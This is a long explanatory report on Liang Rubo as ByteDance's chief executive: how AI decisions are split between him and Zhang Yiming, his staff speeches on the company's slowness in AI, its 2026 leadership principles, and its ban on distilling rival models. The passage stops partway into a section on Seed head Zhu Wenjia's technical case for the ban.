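# Liang Rubo as chief executive of ByteDance and the company's pursuit of AGI

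## Liang Rubo, Zhang Yiming and who decides on AI at ByteDance

Liang Rubo is the chief executive of ByteDance, a private internet company based in Beijing that he and Zhang Yiming founded in 2012. Its best-known products are the short-video app TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and the news aggregator Toutiao, all of which depend on algorithms that choose items for each user. ByteDance also makes the workplace software Feishu, sold abroad as Lark, and runs a cloud business, Volcano Engine. In August 2023 it launched Doubao, an AI assistant whose overseas version is Dola. It has since added Seedance, a model that generates video.

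Liang took over from Zhang as chief executive in 2021. He has since told employees that AI is the company's first priority, but Zhang has stayed close to the AI work, so it is unclear how much of its direction Liang sets.

### Large language models, Seed and AGI

Doubao runs on a large language model, an AI model that produces language by predicting text. Developers first pre-train the model on vast amounts of general text, then use post-training to shape its behaviour and skills, for example in conversation or programming.

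At ByteDance, this work is done by Seed, a research division for large AI models set up in 2023. Seed has about 1,000 people, according to 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*. They work on language, images, video, speech, robotics, scientific problems and agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions). Seed's first head was Zhu Wenjia, a ByteDance veteran who once ran Toutiao. Wu Yonghui, who had spent almost 17 years at Google, took over its research on foundation models in early 2025, and Zhu has reported to him since October 2025.

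Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. It has no agreed test, and companies define the term differently or not at all. Seed's managers have tended to describe it by its hoped-for results. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports a talk that Zhu gave on 3 December 2026, the first in which a Seed manager systematically explained the division's thinking to outsiders. Zhu spoke of curing diseases, finding new materials and uncovering laws of physics. He gave no criterion for judging whether ByteDance had achieved AGI.

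### From co-founder to chief executive

Liang and Zhang have been friends since university, as the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance CEO wants to whip employees into shape* notes, and Liang had helped Zhang found another company before ByteDance. Much of what is known about Liang's career at ByteDance comes from Zhang's letter to staff on the succession, which the company published. By Zhang's account, Liang finished Zhang's code for new systems, bought and installed servers, and developed recruitment policies and management systems. He headed research and development, then Lark and "Efficiency Engineering", and then human resources. Zhang lists no AI research among Liang's work, and recommended him for his strengths in management, organisation and social engagement.

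Zhang described himself in nearly opposite terms. He wrote that he lacked some of the skills of an ideal manager and was more interested in analysing organisations than in managing people. He said he had followed machine learning closely before 2017, but had since found so little time for it that he sometimes struggled to keep up in technology meetings. He wanted to be free of daily management so that he could study again and work on long-term strategy, company culture and social responsibility.

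The announcement came on 20 May 2021. The letter leaked as an internal memo before the company put it on its blog, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance CEO Steps Down* (2021). It set out a six-month transition in which the two men would work side by side, with Zhang moving to his new role at the end of the year. Some press reports, including Murphy and Ding's *ByteDance Founder Quits Board, Source Says* (2021), say Liang replaced Zhang in May, but that was the month of the announcement. By 2 November Liang was writing to staff as chief executive, and the Global Times took the reorganisation he announced that day as a sign that the handover had finished on schedule. Murphy and Ding also reported, citing company sources, that Zhang had given up his board seat and that Liang now chaired the five-person board. ByteDance would not confirm whether Zhang kept any official role.

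The letter of 2 November was Liang's first to all staff as chief executive. It divided the company into six business units:

- Douyin, which absorbed Toutiao, the Xigua video platform and the search and encyclopaedia products, and so held most of the consumer business in China.
- TikTok, under Shou Zi Chew, who gave up his second job as ByteDance's chief financial officer. He also took charge of newer lines such as e-commerce outside China.
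- Dali Education, which gained a vocational training business after a government crackdown on education technology. It had already laid off most of its staff, as KrASIA reported.
- Lark, the workplace software.
- Volcano Engine, the cloud business, which appears in some English reports as BytePlus.
- Nuverse, the games business.

Liang's stated reason was that the business lines were maturing and needed "flexibility to address their own unique challenges", according to Verdict. But he also wrote in the letter, "Leaders of these business units will report to me," as quoted in CGTN's *ByteDance to establish six business units in reorganization* (2021). The finance department would report to him as well, according to Bloomberg (2021), which saw the memo and said it named no replacement for Chew.

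AI had no unit of its own. ByteDance had run an AI Lab since 2016, but much of the lab's work served existing products such as Toutiao and Douyin. By contrast, in August 2026 the company's newest definition of its core businesses put AI beside information platforms and transaction services, according to 财新网's *字节跳动开全员会复盘AI业务进展 称大模型被海外竞对拉开差距* (2026).

### Who directs the AI work

An organisation chart that The Information last updated in March 2025 lists Liang as chief executive and chair, with 12 executives reporting to him. In June 2026 he told a conference that climbing the "AI peak" was the most important thing for ByteDance, and that the company had been narrowing its range of businesses to focus on AI and, within AI, on better models.

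According to the same chart, Zhang has no executive title or board seat, but his super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, give him control of the company Liang runs.

Zhang never withdrew very far from the company. In late 2021 people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that he still joined high-level management discussions in virtual meetings and group chats, and that he worked mainly on industry trends, new opportunities and long-term strategy. The Information argued that his lack of a title made decisions at ByteDance harder to trace. In January 2024, when Liang told a meeting of all employees that the company had reacted too slowly, Zhang did not speak, and the South China Morning Post described him as an adviser to Liang.

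But by then he was already busy with AI. From the last quarter of 2023 he frequently met AI researchers, including doctoral students, as part of ByteDance's recruiting, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, which 雷峰网 cites. He reportedly began attending Seed's technical reviews regularly in the second half of 2025. In July 2026 he told Seed that it would not rely on distillation, the training of a model on another model's outputs, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026).

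Two months later Bloomberg reported that Zhang was personally overseeing a model for real-time spatial video. According to *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* (Constantin, 2026), the model would build on Seedance and generate interactive virtual worlds at about 20 frames per second. Cloud computers would do the rendering, so that ByteDance's Pico headsets could be simpler and cheaper. In November Zhang told an all-hands meeting of the AI teams that ByteDance would catch up with the frontier in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

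Bloomberg's account of the video model relies on unnamed people, one of whom warned that the plans could change, and a ByteDance spokesperson did not respond to its request for comment. The claim that Zhang gives half his time to Seed is weaker. It comes from the investor Xu Xin, who made it on a podcast while urging the head of another company to spend less time on management, and it reached a wider audience through an opinion column, 钛媒体's *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？*. The column gives no basis for her claim. Still, the reports come from several outlets over five years and are consistent with one another. Zhang recruits the researchers, addresses the teams and oversees a product, which is more than the word "adviser" suggests.

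It is unclear whether Zhang makes the decisions on AI and Liang carries them out. 银杏科技's *这一次，张一鸣为何亲自发声？* (2026), a self-published commentary, takes roughly that view, treating Liang as the executor of Zhang's long-held business philosophy. For example, Zhang laid down the policy on distillation to Seed in July, Liang defended building models in-house to the whole company in August, and Zhu said in December that Seed had discussed distillation internally and decided against it. Zhang spoke first, which fits the commentary's view, but he, Liang and Seed's managers could also have reached the decision together beforehand.

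People below both men seem to make some of the decisions. In late 2025 Zeng Yan, a leading researcher on Seedance, wanted to train a video model with at least 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Some colleagues thought 100 billion would be safer, because of the cost and the risk of failure. At a formal review inside Seed, Wu and Zhou Chang, then in charge of visual generation, backed the larger model. Neither Liang nor Zhang has a part in the decision in that account, which comes from the Chinese outlet 36Kr by way of 雷峰网.

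Knowing who Seed's head reports to would help settle the question, but the available description is vague. 邓 and 张 write that Seed has been organisationally independent since its founding and that its head reports directly to "top management", which could mean Liang, Zhang or both. It is also unknown who approves Seed's budget, and whether Liang or Zhang has ever had to give in to the other in a disagreement about AI.

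There is thus much better evidence that Liang has authority over the company's structure and declared priorities than that he has any over the direction of research. This arrangement may fit what Zhang intended in 2021, when he kept long-term strategy for himself and complained that he had lost touch with machine learning. AI has since become ByteDance's main long-term bet, and on that view Zhang is doing the job he said he was leaving the chief executive's office to do.

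### How Liang's words reach the public

Liang has made most of his comments about AI to employees. Outsiders know of them through several sources, some more trustworthy than others.

ByteDance sometimes publishes Liang's words itself. *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave* (Lim, 2024) reports that the company posted excerpts from the January 2024 speech on its account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. Such excerpts are strong evidence that Liang used those words and that the company was content for the public to read them, but they may not reflect the balance of the speech, since the company chose what to leave out.

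Other remarks reach the press through unnamed sources. In *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会*, 吕 (2026) says only that the news outlet Yicai had "learned" of the all-hands meeting of 6 August 2026, then gives a selection of what Liang said. 吕 reports that Liang accepted ByteDance would lag for a while and spoke favourably of Doubao and Seedance. 财新网 was harsher in its headline on the same meeting, reporting that overseas competitors had widened their lead in large models. The two reports are compatible but give different impressions of Liang's mood.

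Such accounts can differ widely on facts, as reports of Zhang's November 2026 speech show. *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (第一财经, 2026) cites sources of the Chinese outlet The Paper, who said he had described Seed's pre-training data as still too small. *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争* (杨, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who said he had described the data as several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the leading competitors, which would mean a factor of at least a hundred. Three weeks later Zhu cited an industry estimate that the frontier laboratories had several times as much data as Chinese companies. Both versions of the speech give 2029 or 2030 as the earliest date for catching up, so that date is fairly reliable, but the size of the data gap remains uncertain.

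Liang also speaks at product events, where reporters can hear him directly. These talks commit him publicly in a way that a leaked remark does not, but they are also meant to win customers. At Volcano Engine's conference on 23 June 2026, which 王 (2026) covered in *梁汝波：字节跳动2026年将“攀登AI高峰*, he promised lasting investment in its business of selling access to AI models. At a Lark event on 15 September, the subject of Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*, he promised more resources for corporate customers, the people most likely to be listening.

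Letters and emails leave less room for mishearing, but the press often prints only parts of them. For example, 凤凰网科技's *梁汝波发全员邮件* (2026) mixes quotation and paraphrase in reporting the email Liang sent to all staff on 29 June 2026 about the company's culture and its principles for managers. Readers of English also rely on translations, and two outlets may translate the same Chinese phrase differently.

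These reports may not be based on full transcripts of the all-hands speeches, so Liang may have talked about subjects that the coverage does not mention.

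## What Liang told employees about reacting too slowly

Liang's earliest known complaints about how ByteDance worked concerned its size and rules. In 2021 the investment firm Source Code Capital hosted a talk he gave to entrepreneurs, which it summarised in *How An Organization of Over 100,000 Employees Maintain its Vitality*. He said managers usually feel a strong urge to clarify company policies. He compared this urge to gravity, saying that unless a company resists, it collects more and more rules and becomes rigid. In late 2022 he told employees that ByteDance needed to "get fit and beef up the muscle", which the South China Morning Post took as a hint of job cuts. At least three rounds of lay-offs followed in 2023.

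### The speech of 30 January 2024

As far as is publicly known, Liang first tied this complaint to AI in an online speech to the whole company on 30 January 2024. He said that ByteDance lacked a sense of crisis, and that his greatest worry was that it was becoming mediocre and would no longer break new ground. *ByteDance Is Becoming Mediocre, CEO Says* (Lv, 2024) lists the symptoms he described: inefficiency, sluggishness and low standards.

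Liang used AI as his example of sluggishness. ByteDance reviews its technology every six months, but GPT, OpenAI's series of large language models, did not come up in the reviews until 2023, although OpenAI had released GPT-1 in 2018. Liang said good start-ups were quicker. According to Ye in *TikTok owner ByteDance’s chief warns against mediocrity as AI brings disruption*, he said they notice new projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then try to buy them or form partnerships.

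Some reports mistook Liang's remark about GPT for one about ChatGPT. Lim and the South China Morning Post, in *ByteDance CEO berates staff for reacting too slowly to ChatGPT*, both wrote that staff had only begun discussing ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so a half-yearly review could hardly have covered it much sooner. Liang was complaining that staff had taken almost five years to start discussing GPT.

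His best-known example of inefficiency was a task that ByteDance first expected to take 1,000 man-days. After a thorough review, it lowered the estimate to 15. Lim reports these figures in man-days, while Lv reports them in days. The difference matters because 1,000 days is nearly three years, whereas 20 people could do 1,000 man-days of work in ten weeks. Lim's version is more plausible because man-days are a common unit for planning software projects. Whichever unit is right, the example is better evidence of a careless first estimate than of slow work.

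Reports of another example also differ. In Lv's account, a former employee told his old colleagues that he had done six months' worth of ByteDance work in one month at his new company. According to Ye, Liang said more generally that ByteDance took six months over projects a start-up could finish in one. The comparison in Lv's version is only the impression of one person, who had chosen to leave ByteDance.

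Liang linked these problems to the company's growth. According to Lv, Liang said that the staff grew from 10,000 to more than 100,000 between 2019 and 2021, and that efficiency then fell 30% compared with other teams. Lv does not explain how ByteDance measured efficiency or which teams it used for the comparison.

Liang's reported goals for 2024 were a stronger sense of crisis, more social responsibility and a focus on a few key businesses. TechNode's *CEO states enhancing sense of crisis is primary goal for ByteDance* (2024), which drew on The Paper, adds that he wanted staff to think as if it were the first day of a start-up. None of the reported goals mentioned AI, which he was using at this point mainly to illustrate a problem with the organisation.

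### Whether Liang blamed his staff

Many headlines presented the speech as a scolding. Caixin's *Daily Tech Roundup* (2024) described Liang as lambasting staff for complacency. Two hours later, Caixin's website published the Bloomberg report on which that item was based under a milder headline, *ByteDance Was Late to AI Party, CEO Says in All-Hands Meeting* (2024). Other Chinese technology bosses were criticising their companies at the time, which may have encouraged the harsher reading. A day earlier, Tencent's Pony Ma had told staff that the company's games business had "achieved nothing" in the past year.

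The wording ByteDance released was gentler. "We are not sensitive enough to external changes," Liang said, in the translation that Slashdot's *ByteDance CEO Urges Staff To Resist Mediocrity After Missing Initial AI Wave* (2024) reproduces from Bloomberg. Ye's translation has "our company" instead of "we". Lim quotes nearly the same phrase, but as a complaint about employees rather than the company.

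Liang's examples also suggest that management was partly responsible. Senior people presumably decide what a company-wide technology review covers, and Lv reports that Liang wanted a stronger sense of crisis "at the organizational management level". Zhang was chief executive for the first three and a half years after GPT-1, and Liang for the year before GPT came up in a review. Liang had also run human resources before his promotion, so he was probably involved in the hiring he now blamed for inefficiency. His "we" included the leadership, but no report quotes him naming himself, Zhang or any other manager.

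Although the headlines misstated whom Liang blamed, ordinary employees had reason to take the speech as a warning. He said ByteDance would widen the gap in rewards between its best and worst performers. The South China Morning Post expected this to affect thousands of employees, including product design staff whose bonuses had reached six months' salary. The company promised product managers pay rises to compensate.

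### How late ByteDance was

Measuring ByteDance's delay from GPT-1 is harsh, because GPT-1 was a small research model whose importance is much easier to see in hindsight. GPT-3 is a fairer starting point because it was far larger. Slides from Tsinghua University (2023) date it to May 2020, so ByteDance would have held about five half-yearly reviews after its release without discussing GPT.

Some Chinese researchers had reacted much sooner. Another set of slides from Tsinghua University shows that the university and the start-up Zhipu had their own language-model design, GLM, six months after GPT-3. They released a 130-billion-parameter model before ChatGPT existed.

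| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| November 2020 | Tsinghua and Zhipu introduce GLM |
| August 2022 | Tsinghua and Zhipu release GLM-130B |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| During 2023 | GPT first comes up in ByteDance's technical reviews |
| March and April 2023 | Baidu and Alibaba launch their chatbots |
| August 2023 | ByteDance launches Doubao |
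| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, a reasoning model |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model |

These dates support Liang's claim that ByteDance was slow to see the importance of language models, even by Chinese standards. Some of its researchers may still have been working on them, since the company already had its AI Lab and its reviews did not necessarily cover everything researchers were pursuing. Liang was describing a lack of attention among those who set the company's priorities.

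Liang's comparison with start-ups is less reliable, partly because it is unclear what he said. In Ye's report, the companies with better models had created them between 2018 and 2021, while in Lv's, the start-ups themselves dated from as early as 2018. Either version fits Zhipu, which was founded in 2019 and was among the first companies in China to explore large models, according to teaching slides by ZOMI. But the same slides date StepFun, another Chinese developer of large models, to June 2023, and DeepSeek was also founded in 2023. Because these later companies managed without the early start that helped the pioneers, ByteDance's delay cannot fully explain its later position.

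The delay did little lasting damage to Doubao's popularity. The chatbot came out five months after Baidu's and four months after Alibaba's, but by the last quarter of 2024 it had more daily users than any other Chinese AI assistant.

### DeepSeek and the speech of 13 February 2025

The start-up DeepSeek launched its app on 11 January 2025 and had more than 20 million daily users within 21 days, according to Lv (2025) in *ByteDance’s Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage*. The app passed ByteDance's Doubao on 28 January. Much of the excitement was about R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. R1 performed about as well as some of the leading models at a much lower cost.

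Liang discussed R1 at an all-hands meeting on 13 February. Lv reports him saying that long chains of thought were not new to the industry, since OpenAI had released a model that used them the previous September. He said ByteDance had recognised them as a major technical change but responded too slowly, and could have achieved similar results sooner if it had given them more attention.

A year earlier, Liang had described a different failing, in which ByteDance went years without noticing the importance of GPT. The company did notice reasoning models, but DeepSeek released its own only about four months after o1. ByteDance needed to move researchers and computing power to a new idea quickly, before anyone could be sure it would work, and watching GitHub more closely would not have helped it do that.

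Liang's goals for 2025 partly addressed this. ByteDance would pursue the upper limits of "intelligence" instead of chasing daily users for any one product, including Doubao. He expected this to encourage more experiments and make the company less likely to miss important technical milestones. He also wanted ByteDance to explore new ways for people to interact with AI and to gain more from economies of scale. The priority on intelligence made sense after January, when Doubao's lead in users had done so little to protect it from a rival with a model people wanted to try.

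He also changed his tone, dropping the "sense of crisis" and returning to "pragmatic romance", a phrase Zhang had introduced at a company anniversary in 2019.

Liang may also have repeated his remark about GPT, but this is uncertain. Lv attributes it to the February speech, along with the claim that leading AI start-ups had begun work between 2018 and 2021. Both points are so close to what Ye reported in 2024 that Yicai, Lv's outlet, may have carried them over as background. The 2025 article is also loosely edited in places. It converts 3.5 trillion yuan into 482.5 million dollars, which is too low by a factor of a thousand. However, Lv did not simply copy from Lv's own 2024 article, which did not contain the full range of years. Lv's explicit attribution makes it somewhat more likely that Liang did repeat himself, but settling the question would require a second account. This doubt does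 not affect the remarks about DeepSeek, which could not have come from the earlier speech.

### The leadership principles of June 2026

On the evening of 29 June 2026, Liang emailed all staff a revised statement of ByteDance's culture. The company had last updated its leadership principles in 2022, and Liang said it had reviewed them because of changes in the industry and the needs of the organisation. He left the mission, "inspire creativity, enrich life", unchanged. He added that ByteDance had pursued it in the same way from the era of recommendation algorithms to the era of AI, by turning computation into intelligence and using intelligence to improve creativity and experience.

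The new list has ten principles. 证券时报's *时隔四年，字节跳动CEO梁汝波再发全员信* names several of them, and most answer a complaint from 2024:

- "Have a sense of crisis and keep an external perspective" is now a principle of its own. It addresses the inattention that Liang had illustrated with GPT.
- "Dare to set high goals" is new, as is a call to do work of larger significance. Liang had complained of low standards.
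- "Go deep into the front line" is also now a separate principle. Middle and senior managers must regularly deal with products and users directly, instead of relying on reports.
- "Context over Control" gets new emphasis. It means giving teams the information they need to make decisions themselves, with fewer approvals.

According to 证券时报, Liang told managers to cut layers of approval, repetitive meetings and useless reports, and not to judge their work only by short-term revenue and monthly data. 王小娟 (2026) adds in *字节梁汝波发布全员邮件* that middle managers who only pass on information will matter less and less.

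Both reports say that the principles will be central to managers' promotions and annual appraisals, and that managers who produce no results or lose touch with the front line will have their responsibilities changed. 上海证券报's *时隔四年，字节跳动新调整* (2026) reports that ByteDance would first apply the principles in its half-year performance review for 2026. These accounts paraphrase the sanctions, and the passages that 凤凰网科技 reproduces from the email do not mention any, so it is hard to tell how strict Liang's own wording was.

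The effect of a management principle like "Context over Control" depends heavily on enforcement. 李小东 (2026), in *字节正式打响管理变革第一枪*, traces the idea to Netflix's culture handbook and notes that Zhang was promoting it at ByteDance nearly ten years ago. 李小东 argues that nobody has faced consequences for ignoring it since then, and that teams accumulated approvals and meetings as the company grew. He thinks AI has made the problem more urgent because the technology can change before a decision passes through several layers of management.

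He also doubts that appraisals will be enough. Managers feel secure when they can approve and correct work, and delegating means giving up that control while still answering for the results. If they keep stepping in, their teams learn to pass every decision upwards. It is also somewhat ironic that Liang, who warned in 2021 about the pull towards more rules, was now using a formal list of principles, backed by appraisals, to make managers rely less on formal controls. When he told staff in August that overseas competitors had widened their lead, the new principles were less than six weeks old, too recent to have made much difference.

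## AGI as a stated goal and the decision to build models in-house

In 2024 and early 2025 Liang talked mostly about what ByteDance had missed, but in 2026 he said more about where it was going. In January, June and September he described AI as a "peak" to climb. In August he told staff that the company believed in AGI and would keep building its own models, even if it fell behind for a while. In practice, this meant ByteDance would not distil its rivals' models, and reports soon disagreed about why.

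### The "peak" in January and June

At the January 2026 all-hands meeting, Liang announced "Scaling New Heights" as the company's keyword for the year. *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI* (Sun, 2026) reports that the peak he had in mind was Doubao and Dola. He placed ByteDance's foundation models in the top tier in China, and its image and video models in the leading tier internationally. He said Doubao was growing quickly but still trailed the world's best.

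Liang backed the slogan with a theory about the technology industry. He said that a major opportunity had come along every 15 to 20 years over the past 50 years, and that Microsoft, Google and Apple had succeeded by seizing the PC, the web and mobile respectively. He described each opportunity as a higher peak than the last, and AI as at least as significant as the PC and the internet. He also said that companies that had climbed one peak often had a better chance at the next. Apple started with PCs and Google with the web, he said, but both did well in mobile, and Google was now well placed in AI.

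This theory does not fit the AI race very well, because OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field without having succeeded in an earlier era. If it held, it would be encouraging for ByteDance, which grew up with the mobile internet.

Liang also said that companies had less and less time to reach each peak. The contest over PCs lasted more than a decade, whereas the iPhone came out in 2007 and by 2011 it was clear that iPhone and Android had won. If AI followed the mobile timetable from the launch of ChatGPT, the contest would be settled by about the end of 2026. Liang does not seem to have expected that, since 王 reports that in June he told Volcano Engine's conference the AI industry was still at an early stage.

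In the January speech, Liang also made an early version of the argument about computation and intelligence in his June email. He said ByteDance's first recommendation system used a lot of computing power because it chose new items every time a user refreshed the feed, but the company accepted this to give users a better experience. He wanted ByteDance's models to reach the front of the industry and its assistants to bring together its existing services. He also thought the models would become more rounded if the company served both consumers and businesses.

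By June the peak had become "AI" in general, and Liang called climbing it the company's most important task. He also said selling access to models through Volcano Engine was now one of ByteDance's core businesses.

### The all-hands meeting of 6 August 2026

Liang gave his fullest known account of the company's AI strategy at an online meeting on 6 August, a week after ByteDance merged the Doubao and Feishu product teams. Zhao Qi, who runs the merged team, and Tan Dai, who heads the new division that sells to businesses, also took part.

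According to 李宇彤 (2026), in *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会！*, Liang described ByteDance's three core businesses, AI, information platforms and transaction services, as closely related, since all of them turn computation into intelligence. He then set out the principles by which ByteDance chooses its strategy, which 陈大壮 and 阳一 (2026), in *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的*, report in the most detail:

- "Height first" (高度优先) means creating additional value for society.
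- "Thick trunk" (粗主干) means concentrating on a few especially important and closely related things. A trunk business is large in itself and also helps other businesses grow.
- "Optimise for the long term" (优化长期) means keeping users and social value at the centre, and not wavering because of short-term fluctuations.

For AI, these principles meant believing in AGI and sticking to in-house development.

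Liang's example of a trunk was Douyin, which supports ByteDance's e-commerce and local services. He said he hoped Doubao would become one too. 陈大壮 and 阳一 conclude that the company now ranks the two products equally, but the sentence they quote is about the future.

Liang's review of the first half of 2026 was mixed. He said Doubao had stayed competitive among consumer apps and Seedance remained state of the art, but the leading foreign language models had pulled further ahead, whereas in January he had spoken only of a gap. Reports of the August speech also do not repeat his claim that ByteDance's foundation models were in China's top tier, and by then Zhang had told Seed to accept falling behind its main domestic rivals too. 财新网 suggests that programming was a particular weakness, describing Doubao's models as fairly strong at understanding language and images but unremarkable at coding,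 the skill behind Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026.

Liang asked staff to accept that the language models would lag for some time. He said ByteDance would work on the basics, and that the most important thing was that "the movements do not lose their shape" (动作不要变形). The phrase suggests an athlete whose technique deteriorates under pressure. Here it presumably meant that Seed should not abandon its methods in order to catch up quickly.

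He then said a press report from the previous day had attributed the in-house policy to external pressure, which he called a wild guess. He said the real reason was that ByteDance wanted the team to delay gratification and lay good technical foundations, which were crucial to achieving AGI in the long run.

The main points of this speech are well supported. 李宇彤 and 吕 both report the acceptance of a lag and the denial about external pressure. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) attributes a similar account to people familiar with the meeting. The principles and their explanations rely more on 陈大壮 and 阳一.

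When an employee asked what makes someone talented in the age of AI, Liang said the most important thing was the ability to create value with AI, which involves finding something worth doing, defining the problem and coordinating the resources. He added that AI was improving productivity faster than ByteDance had expected, which made business customers more important.

### The September speech to business customers

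Liang developed that last point at the Lark event on 15 September. He argued that once AI agents are good enough to use, a company needs to integrate them closely with models and with the software its employees use to collaborate. ByteDance had combined its work on Doubao, Lark and Volcano Engine for this reason.

He also returned to the four peaks, but made a larger claim for AI. In January he had said it was at least on a par with the PC and the internet. Now he said its scale far surpassed that of all the earlier peaks, according to Yicai Global. Liang may have become more confident over the year, or he may have been tailoring his message to an audience of customers.

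Liang is known to have mentioned AGI in only one of his 2026 speeches, the one in August. The term does not appear in the reports of his January, June and September speeches.

### How distillation saves time

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The answers are more useful if they include the intermediate reasoning, because the new model can then learn how to reach a result.

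The developer saves time mainly because it does not have to produce good training examples itself. In a December 2026 speech, reproduced at length in 财联社's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026), Zhu Wenjia cited an industry estimate that the frontier laboratories pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. At least half may be synthetic, or AI-generated. He said a laboratory might have to generate 1,000 trillion synthetic tokens to end up with 100 trillion good ones. A few trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data, added in post-training, can greatly improve a model in a short time.

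Distillation can be legitimate, and developers often use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter defending the technique, and Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. The signatories wanted policymakers to deal with unlawful extraction separately, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The political dispute is about companies that take a competitor's outputs without permission, often through false accounts.

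### The ban and the arguments inside Seed

Zhang set out the policy at a Seed meeting in July. According to Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*, he said that AI development needed "long-termism and delayed gratification", and that ByteDance should not use other people's output to climb leaderboards and should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals. Liang's remarks on delayed gratification about two weeks later closely followed Zhang's.

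The most detailed history of the policy comes from the journalist Luo Yihang of the Chinese outlet Guixinren, who relied on anonymous people familiar with the discussions. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises his report in English. Luo writes that in 2023 some ByteDance engineers used GPT's outputs in research on a smaller model. That April the company introduced checks on the use of GPT, and its model team then barred GPT-generated text from the training data. ByteDance later tested whether its models' answers resembled GPT's, partly to catch data annotators who had secretly used GPT for their work.

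Seed's researchers reopened the question at least three times. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some proposed adding answers from leading American models to Seed's own data, but management refused. The idea gained support around the end of 2025, as American laboratories installed Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which US export controls kept out of China. Supporters argued that Seed could make up for its weaker chips with better data, and could use the outputs of frontier models to see which approaches worked instead of testing every one itself, but management again withheld approval.

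The third argument was the fiercest. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a much smaller Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Some Seed researchers suggested, as a compromise, distilling only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Seed could run such models on its own servers, so it would need no false accounts and would face fewer legal risks. Zhang rejected this too. He addressed Seed before the end of July, so the argument over K3 lasted about two weeks at most.

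Seed then wrote the ban on open-weight models into its rules. 吕 reports that Seed enforces it by looking for unusual calls to outside models and filtering its data more strictly. Researchers may still distil ByteDance's own models, which fits TechNode's observation that the first reports did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

Luo's account explains why Zhang, who had rarely spoken at Seed's meetings, spoke at this one, but its claim that the policy dates from 2023 has little independent support. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) and The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* both repeat the date, but they cite Pekingnology for its significance and give no new evidence that the date is correct.

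### Whether TikTok was a reason

The report that Liang dismissed was almost certainly The Information's *ByteDance's Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models*, published the day before. Pekingnology quotes its key sentence, in which people close to the company call ByteDance's "complicated history with the U.S. government" over TikTok "one reason" for the decision. *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (Drecksler, 2026) attributes this explanation to two employees who attended Zhang's meeting. They said that training on the outputs of American models would invite new scrutiny from Washington. It is unclear whether Zhang said this himself or they inferred it.

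Liang rejected the idea that ByteDance builds its own models because of external pressure. That idea treats pressure as the deciding factor, whereas The Information had called it one reason, so his denial does not quite contradict its report. Luo's sources do contradict it, since they said TikTok's future had "almost zero" weight in the decision.

The Next Web argues against the TikTok explanation because ByteDance could not have designed a policy in 2023 to avoid sanctions that the US first threatened in 2026. That rules out those sanctions as a motive, but the US government had tried to ban TikTok as early as 2020, so ByteDance already had good reason to avoid trouble. The company may also have wanted to comply with OpenAI's terms, which restrict the use of its models to build competing ones.

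Zhang's refusal to distil open-weight models is better evidence that he had other motives. If he had cared only about Washington, that compromise would have given him most of what he wanted, though it would still have carried some risk. A White House official had accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's latest model to train K3, so a company that distilled K3 might have been accused of using Anthropic's model indirectly.

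Liang would have found it awkward to tell Chinese staff that fear of Washington was shaping their research, particularly while Beijing was accusing the US of "AI hegemonism". A principled refusal also sounds better to the researchers he wants to recruit. The employees who mentioned TikTok had less obvious reason to invent that explanation, but they may have known less about how Zhang reached his decision.

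Most likely, Zhang and Liang believe in-house development will eventually produce better models, and the danger to TikTok made the short-term drawbacks easier to accept. Judging how much TikTok mattered would require knowing whether ByteDance would keep the ban if the American threat disappeared.

So far the policy has coincided with less trouble from the US. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They did not accuse ByteDance, and as of August neither had Anthropic.

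This fits Liang's and Zhang's account of what Seed does, but it is weak evidence. Investigators detect distillation mainly from patterns in how customers use a model, so they could miss a small or careful effort. It also doesn't show motive, since a company could stay off the list by abstaining out of either principle or fear. China's Ministry of Commerce denied any distillation of American models by Chinese companies while also calling the practice widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

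### Zhu Wenjia's technical case

In his December talk, Zhu gave technical reasons for the ban. He conceded that distillation was the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, but thought it would do lasting harm.

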